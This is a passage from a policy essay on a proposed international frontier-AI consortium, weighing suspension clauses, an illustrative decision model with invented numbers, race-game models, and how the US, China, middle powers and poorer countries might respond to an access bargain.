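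A drafter who could obtain only two of these protections should probably choose preserved capacity and the suspension clause. The capacity would make the clause credible, and a country could lawfully use the capacity only if the consortium failed to supply that country.

### Whether a monopoly with an exit is still permanent

A suspension clause sets a condition under which countries regain the right to build frontier AI, and a right to withdraw lets each country choose when to leave. Either one makes the monopoly indefinite rather than strictly permanent. The ban on biological weapons is also indefinite, and no country has formally left it in more than fifty years.

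An AI monopoly would be easier to break than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which survived North Korea's departure. If a country like India left an AI treaty and started frontier training, the consortium would have a competitor and could no longer safely pause. Other capable countries might then leave too. A right to leave also removes some of the advantage of having no end date, because a country that expects to leave can quietly prepare and choose when to go.

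If the founders insist on strict permanence, they will have to give away enough power at the start that capable countries don't need a way to leave. None of the existing plans does this. If the founders accept a real way to leave, the monopoly will last only as long as those countries think it is worth staying, and the consortium will have a continuing reason to treat them well. Countries that could never build frontier AI would not have that protection, but a treaty could extend it to them. If every recipient could reopen its terms when another country got better ones, as the United Arab Emirates can under its nuclear agreement, any concession the consortium made to keep India from leaving would also be available to Malawi.

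## Judging whether a country gains by accepting

A government that receives the consortium's offer has to compare it with building frontier AI alone, building it with other countries, running open-weight models, and buying access as an ordinary customer without promising anything. The best choice depends mostly on how likely the supply is to fail and what the country could still do if it did.

### A model with invented numbers

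Suppose access is worth A a year. Each year there is a probability q that the supply ends for good. The country then suffers a one-off loss, L, because its hospitals and tax offices have to rebuild their systems. A benefit next year counts for d times as much as the same benefit now. If accepting is worth V in total, then

V = (1 − q)(A + dV) − qL

The country either gets a year of access and is in the same position a year later, or it loses L and gets nothing more. Solving for V gives

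V = ((1 − q)A − qL) / (1 − d(1 − q))

If A = 10, L = 40 and d = 0.95, accepting is worth 200 when the supply never fails. A yearly risk of failure of 2 per cent reduces this to about 130, a risk of 10 per cent to about 34, and a risk of 20 per cent to zero. The inputs are invented, so only the comparisons between the results matter.

Such risks look small but add up. At 2 per cent a year, there is an even chance that the supply lasts at least 34 years. That period falls to 11 years at 6 per cent and to less than seven at 10 per cent. The United States promised India reactor fuel for thirty years and stopped supplying it after nineteen. The risk q covers only permanent cut-offs. A suspension of eighteen days, like the one in June 2026, would mean losing about half a unit on this scale, plus any disruption.

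Now suppose that building alone costs 30 and has a 60 per cent chance of yielding 10 a year, starting five years from now. A permanent yield of 10 is worth 200 when it begins and about 155 today. Multiplying by 60 per cent and subtracting the cost leaves about 63. The country should therefore accept if the yearly risk is below roughly 6 per cent, and build if it is higher.

The 6 per cent threshold depends on the other guesses. If L grows to 100 because the country comes to rely on the service for nearly everything, the threshold falls to 4 per cent. If building has only a 30 per cent chance of success, building is worth about 16, and the country should tolerate a risk of up to 14 per cent.

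A could also be lower than it seems. Bello (2026) points out in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* that the most capable models are often unreleased. A country that buys the best model on sale may therefore still be some way behind the developer's own staff.

| Choice | Invented assumptions | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accept, 2% yearly risk | Worth 10 a year | 130 |
| Accept, 10% yearly risk | Worth 10 a year | 34 |
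| Build alone | Costs 30; 60% chance of 10 a year, five years from now | 63 |
| Build with others | Costs 6; 60% chance of 8 a year, five years from now | 68 |
| Open-weight models, new ones still appearing | Worth 6 a year | 120 |
| Open-weight models, no new releases | Worth 6 now, a fifth less each year | 25 |

### Buying without a promise

A country that is an ordinary customer today can also lose access, but it keeps the right to build. Suppose it faces a 10 per cent risk each year and the same loss of 40, and starts building if it loses access. Its position is then worth about 78, compared with 34 for a country that has promised not to build. The consortium would have to halve the risk to about 5 per cent to make the second country's position worth as much.

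Open-weight models make the consortium's task much harder. Suppose the customer keeps one ready on its own machines, so that it loses only 10 in a cut-off and can then use free models worth 6 a year. Buying without a promise is then worth about 138. To beat that, an access bargain would have to bring the risk of a cut-off below 1.7 per cent a year, which gives access an even chance of lasting forty years, or offer better terms. With a 5 per cent risk, access would have to be worth about 16 a year instead of 10, through lower prices, better models or a larger share of the profits.

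A clause that suspends the ban when supply fails would recover part of the difference. The country would start late and out of practice, so suppose building then takes eight years and has a 40 per cent chance of success. At a 10 per cent risk, the clause raises the value of accepting from 34 to about 50.

However, buying without a promise may become impossible once the treaty exists. If the American and Chinese developers have joined the consortium, nobody else sells frontier AI, and Forethought's draft would exclude a country that refused to sign from AI-related trade. The country might also be unable to buy chips, which would ruin its chances of building frontier AI itself. Even a poor offer would then be better than refusing. A country therefore has the most bargaining power while it can still buy elsewhere, and should negotiate before the governments that host frontier developers have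 signed.

### Adding the risk of a catastrophe

The model does not yet account for safety, the main reason for having a monopoly. Suppose that if a country refuses, the race continues, with a 2 per cent chance each year of a catastrophe that ends all further benefits. The value of building alone then falls from 63 to about 31, because the country may not survive to benefit from what it builds. If the monopoly removes this risk completely, the country gains by accepting even if its yearly risk of being cut off is nearly 11 per cent.

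This applies only if the country's decision determines whether the race continues. For the United States and China it probably does. Malawi would get the same safety benefit whether or not it signed, so it has little reason to accept bad terms for the sake of safety. Middle powers are in between, since one alone might not affect the race, but ten building AI together could.

### When sharing technology calms a race

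A decision model for one country treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed, whereas *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a leader and a laggard who respond to each other. In each period, both decide whether to fund research, which may produce a useful discovery, an accident that hurts both, or neither. Any discovery might be a decisive breakthrough. The first to make such a breakthrough gains a lasting benefit, and the other suffers a lasting loss.

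The leader can offer a deal in which the laggard stops its research and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one. The gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to racing. No court enforces the deal, so it lasts only if, at every stage, both sides prefer it to racing.

In the model, a large lead prevents a race when ordinary discoveries are not worth much, because a laggard with no hope of winning gives up. When they are more valuable, even a distant laggard keeps going, and a leader with a big lead may see no reason to share. Stafford and Trager call the result the Goldilocks effect. In their worked example, the deal holds only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. At one behind, the laggard would rather race, and at three or more, the leader would rather not share. The effect requires high stakes, and when they make losing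 less harmful, the leader refuses to share at any gap.

Stafford and Trager find that the deal can hold even when the leader cannot see whether the laggard is cheating by doing secret research, for example when the breakthrough is far off or accidents would do a lot of damage. It can also hold when the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, if the leader hands something over on a fixed schedule.

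Their result on money is the most important one for an access bargain. Suppose the leader pays the laggard to stop racing, rather than sharing knowledge with it. The gap then grows, and the leader will pay less and less as the threat from the laggard fades. Eventually the leader could stop paying without starting a race. The laggard can foresee this and will start racing before that point, which gives the leader reason to stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, so the deal fails from the start. This happens when ordinary progress is fast but the breakthrough is a long way off. In other cases, payment works and sharing does not. Where sharing works and payment fails, it is because sharing keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a return to the race.

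Stafford and Trager mention API access as another form of compensation but do not model it. It probably works more like money, because a ministry that uses a hosted model gets its work done but learns little about training the next one, apart from what it can gain by distillation. A bargain that supplies only hosted access and profits therefore leaves recipients without the threat that would make the supplier keep its promises, which is the commitment problem again. The consortium would be easier to trust if it also trained recipients' engineers, but a strict monopoly rules out sharing training methods.

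### When a gap is more dangerous than a tie

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a race is most likely to end in disaster. In its model, two rivals learn about a technology over time. Each can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The stronger version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. A disaster is the worst result for both, and losing is worse the more hostile the rivals are.

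If hostility is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too crude to win, the laggard waits, and catching up raises the risk. If hostility is high and the laggard's technology is fairly good, the laggard gambles. In that case, catching up makes everyone safer, because the laggard can then get the same performance from a version it understands better. Helping a weak or friendly laggard may make a race more dangerous, while helping a capable and hostile one may make it safer.

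Sharing safety research can also backfire. In one of the paper's examples, where hostility is fairly low, both sides hold back at first if the strongest available version has more than a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Below about 17 per cent, both deploy it at every stage. A safety advance that reduced the chance from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore increase the total danger. The paper recommends waiting until the improvement is large, or making the less powerful version safer.

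These are simple models in unfinished drafts, but an experiment gives some support to the result about laggards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also reacted to their opponent's choice in the previous round. How people play a game is only weak evidence of how governments would act, though governments face much higher stakes when they fall behind.

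Two other models deal with what might hold rivals back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that sharing a large enough part of the prize removes the winner-takes-all incentive, and that inspections slow the race during development but can make the final stage less stable. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that share the risk of a disaster but not their technology. The firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high they slow down to let safety research catch up, even without a treaty. In between, either can happen. A longer delay between developing a model and deploying it makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival notices. This is another reason for a treaty to cover the models that developers use internally.

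### The United States and China

The United States would own 52 per cent of the consortium under Forethought's draft, so it has little reason to fear losing access. It would give up part of the profits and some of its companies' freedom. In return, other countries would pay for much of the training, and the United States could slow development without an ally overtaking it. The security benefit depends on China, because the United States could lose its lead if it paused while China kept building.

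For China, the economic case for accepting is weak because it already has frontier developers. If building has a 90 per cent chance of success and pays off immediately, with the other numbers unchanged, it is worth 150, and accepting is better only if the yearly risk is below 1.3 per cent. China could hardly believe the risk was that low with a supplier under American control, because the United States would have an obvious reason to cut it off in a crisis over Taiwan. It is also hard to find a case in which a major power gave up a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

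China would also lose status, because it would have to ask a body led by its main rival for permission to train models, and no amount of hosted access would compensate for that. The only version China might accept is one in which it owns and controls the consortium jointly with the United States. Access would then be a minor part of a decision about sharing power.

An allied monopoly that excluded China could be worse than no monopoly. If the monopoly slowed China but could not stop it, China would resemble the frustrated laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model, which is hostile, behind, and capable enough to gamble. They suggest other countries might reduce the danger by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. But they prefer reducing hostility, and they warn against applying their results too generally.

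### Middle powers

Middle powers differ most in their motives, even when their AI industries are similar. If a country mainly wants economic growth, a low price and a good model may be enough. If it fears an attack or a blockade, it needs a copy of the model on its own soil or a vote on suspensions of access. A country that wants recognition may reject an offer that lacks it, even if the other terms are generous.

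*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) gives examples of this last motive. Canada's national computing programme also signals that Canada is a peer in the global computing market. South Koreans have worked on language models that present their country's history as they understand it, because imported models give evasive answers. France has worked with India and the United Arab Emirates towards a third centre of AI power alongside the United States and China.

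A bargain could easily satisfy some of these wishes. South Korea does not need to train a frontier model to get better answers about its history, since fine-tuning a supplied one would probably be enough. The wish to be a peer is much harder to satisfy, because a consortium with founders and recipients creates the two classes that such a country objects to. It might accept a seat on the governing board and a research site, even if these made little difference to its access.

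Governments may also describe one motive as another. A minister who wants a national AI company for prestige or jobs will often talk about security. One test is whether the government would accept a secure domestic copy of a foreign model. If it refuses even with strong guarantees, it probably wanted something other than access.

### Countries that could not build anyway

Suppose a poor country with few engineers has a 5 per cent chance of success. Building is then worth about −22, so the country loses nothing directly by promising not to build. This doesn't show that it would gain from every offer.

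In the invented example, open-weight models are worth 120 while new ones keep being released and 25 once releases stop. A country that uses them for school exercises and crop advice could lose more from the end of new releases than it gains from a hosted frontier model that its people can barely afford. It should compare the offer with what the market would otherwise provide.

Malawi's signature may make little difference, though, because if the large countries create the monopoly, the free models will stop improving whether or not Malawi signs. Signing would then at least bring it some access and a share of the profits. Countries in this position would do better to negotiate early, as a group, for a commitment that the consortium will keep releasing older models or serve them at cost.

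Nor would they all accept just because they have nothing to lose in practice, as the dispute over enrichment showed.

### What governments have done since June 2026

Government spending is a useful check on these arguments, but many of the largest programmes began before the June suspension, so the suspension cannot explain them. The Emirates have reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The European Union's InvestAI programme, which aims to raise €200 billion, also predates the suspension. Three days before the suspension, Blackman (2026) reported in *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* that Britain had announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, including a £750 million supercomputer in Edinburgh.

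Britain's first contracts under a new scheme for British AI companies, announced on 2 December, were much smaller. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) describes the scheme as support for cutting-edge technology. According to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards First Sovereign AI Contracts Worth £5.1 Million* (2026), Arondite received £3.1 million for AI that works in difficult frontline conditions, and Doubleword received £2 million to reduce the cost of running models on British machines. Neither project would give Britain a frontier model, but both suit a country that expects to depend on others to train models and wants more control over how it uses them.

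Canada has sought both access to foreign AI and independence from it. Constantin reported that it supported the June proposal for an American-led AI alliance. By September it was promoting an AI alliance with Germany (Hogg, 2026, *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like*). In late October, Prime Minister Mark Carney made an announcement on digital sovereignty at a Montreal AI institute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* describes a strategy of domestic capacity, targeted laws and coalitions on particular issues.

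Europe is making the most direct attempt to build its own frontier AI. Governments have agreed to set up a European Future AI Lab with private partners to work on frontier models and reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The lab has initial funding of more than €1 billion and should open in the second quarter of 2027.

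Most governments are therefore buying access and paying for some protection against losing it. This roughly matches the best policy in the model when buying access requires no promise. But the protection often depends on the same supplier as the access. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index in which about 70 per cent of national AI projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

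The United Arab Emirates has already made something like a partial access bargain. It accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China, and obtained an agreement for a five-gigawatt AI campus. It did not promise to stop developing AI, and it still builds its own Falcon models. This suggests that a rich middle power will give up some freedom in foreign policy for computing power, but it doesn't show that such a country would also give up development.

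### The Oxford blueprint for building together

The best-developed plan for building AI jointly came before the suspension. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), written by 29 researchers including several at Oxford, argues that countries without frontier AI must either adopt American or Chinese systems and leave themselves open to exploitation by the suppliers, or hold back and fall behind economically and militarily. The paper proposes a partnership that pools chips, researchers and data and guarantees its members access to the models.

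Pooling makes economic sense because ten countries that share one training run each pay a tenth of the price. Abecassis and colleagues also think the partnership would be worthwhile even if it never reached the frontier, since it would leave its members with data centres, trained people and a stronger negotiating position.

It would start far behind. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to about 79,000 H100 chips, compared with 231,000 for China and more than a million for the United States. At the speeds assumed earlier, 79,000 chips would take five to twelve months to complete one run of 10^27 operations, and could do nothing else during that time. The European Union's planned "gigafactories", with more than 100,000 chips each, would help a great deal.

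Money is a problem too. The blueprint projects that a leading training run will cost $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that a leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion by 2028. On those figures, the European lab's first billion would not pay for one leading run in the year it opens. The blueprint proposes betting on better methods instead of matching American spending. Nobody can count on that working, but it could, as DeepSeek came close to the frontier with fewer resources.

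The blueprint also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left long ago for American companies, and it is unclear how many would return. The partnership would also still need American chips, so the US government could obstruct it with the same export controls that make members want the partnership.

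The blueprint argues for its own proposal, and its table comparing the options rates the partnership more favorably than these difficulties justify. The partnership might plausibly produce a good model somewhat behind the frontier. In the invented example, building together was worth slightly more than building alone, and each country risked 6 instead of 30. That makes the partnership a real alternative to the access bargain for a country like France or Canada.

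By Stafford and Trager's reasoning, a partnership that narrows the gap also gives the leader more reason to offer good terms. But if the partnership gets very close to the leader, its members may no longer want to stop development. The consortium would probably find it easiest to reach a deal when the partnership has staff and working models but is still clearly behind.

### Open-weight models and China's offer

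Chinese developers release many of the best open-weight models, and tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 show how good this alternative has become. In July 2026 the British and American government testing institutes compared its hacking abilities with those of leading closed models, with the American models' safeguards switched off. Woodward and Rogoyski report that on a simulated company network with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. In 41 tests on flaws in browser software, it never took full control, while the best closed models did so in about twenty.

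This gap may hardly matter to a tax office or a school system, but it matters a lot to a country defending itself against attackers who have the best closed models. Giving up Kimi K3 does not make a country safer from these attackers, because they can download it too.

Politics could also limit this alternative. Reports in July that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models led 179 founders and member companies to sign a letter of protest, and Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint statement defending open weights. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep copies of models they have lawfully obtained, and the machines to run them, in case they lose the right to download new ones.

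China offers developing countries more than free models. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a China-sponsored resolution, with more than 140 co-sponsors, on helping countries build AI capacity. A year later, China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation headquartered in Shanghai. None of this requires a country to give up frontier development. A government that wants training, cheap models and some recognition as a partner may prefer China's offer to an access bargain that requires it to promise never to develop frontier AI.

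A country that takes the offer still has to find the chips and electricity to run a free model. Support for the UN resolution shows that countries like the idea of help with AI, but it is little evidence of how much help they have received. China has also made no binding promise to release future models. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that it could stop releasing them, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. A country would keep the copies it had, but would depend on China for anything newer.

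Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can preserve some freedom to choose between the United States and China if they act together. An access bargain that included both countries would remove that choice at the frontier, and developing countries would lose their main alternative through a deal between two other governments. Their best time to ask for guarantees is therefore while China is still outside the consortium, because the consortium then has to offer something better than Chinese models they can download for free.
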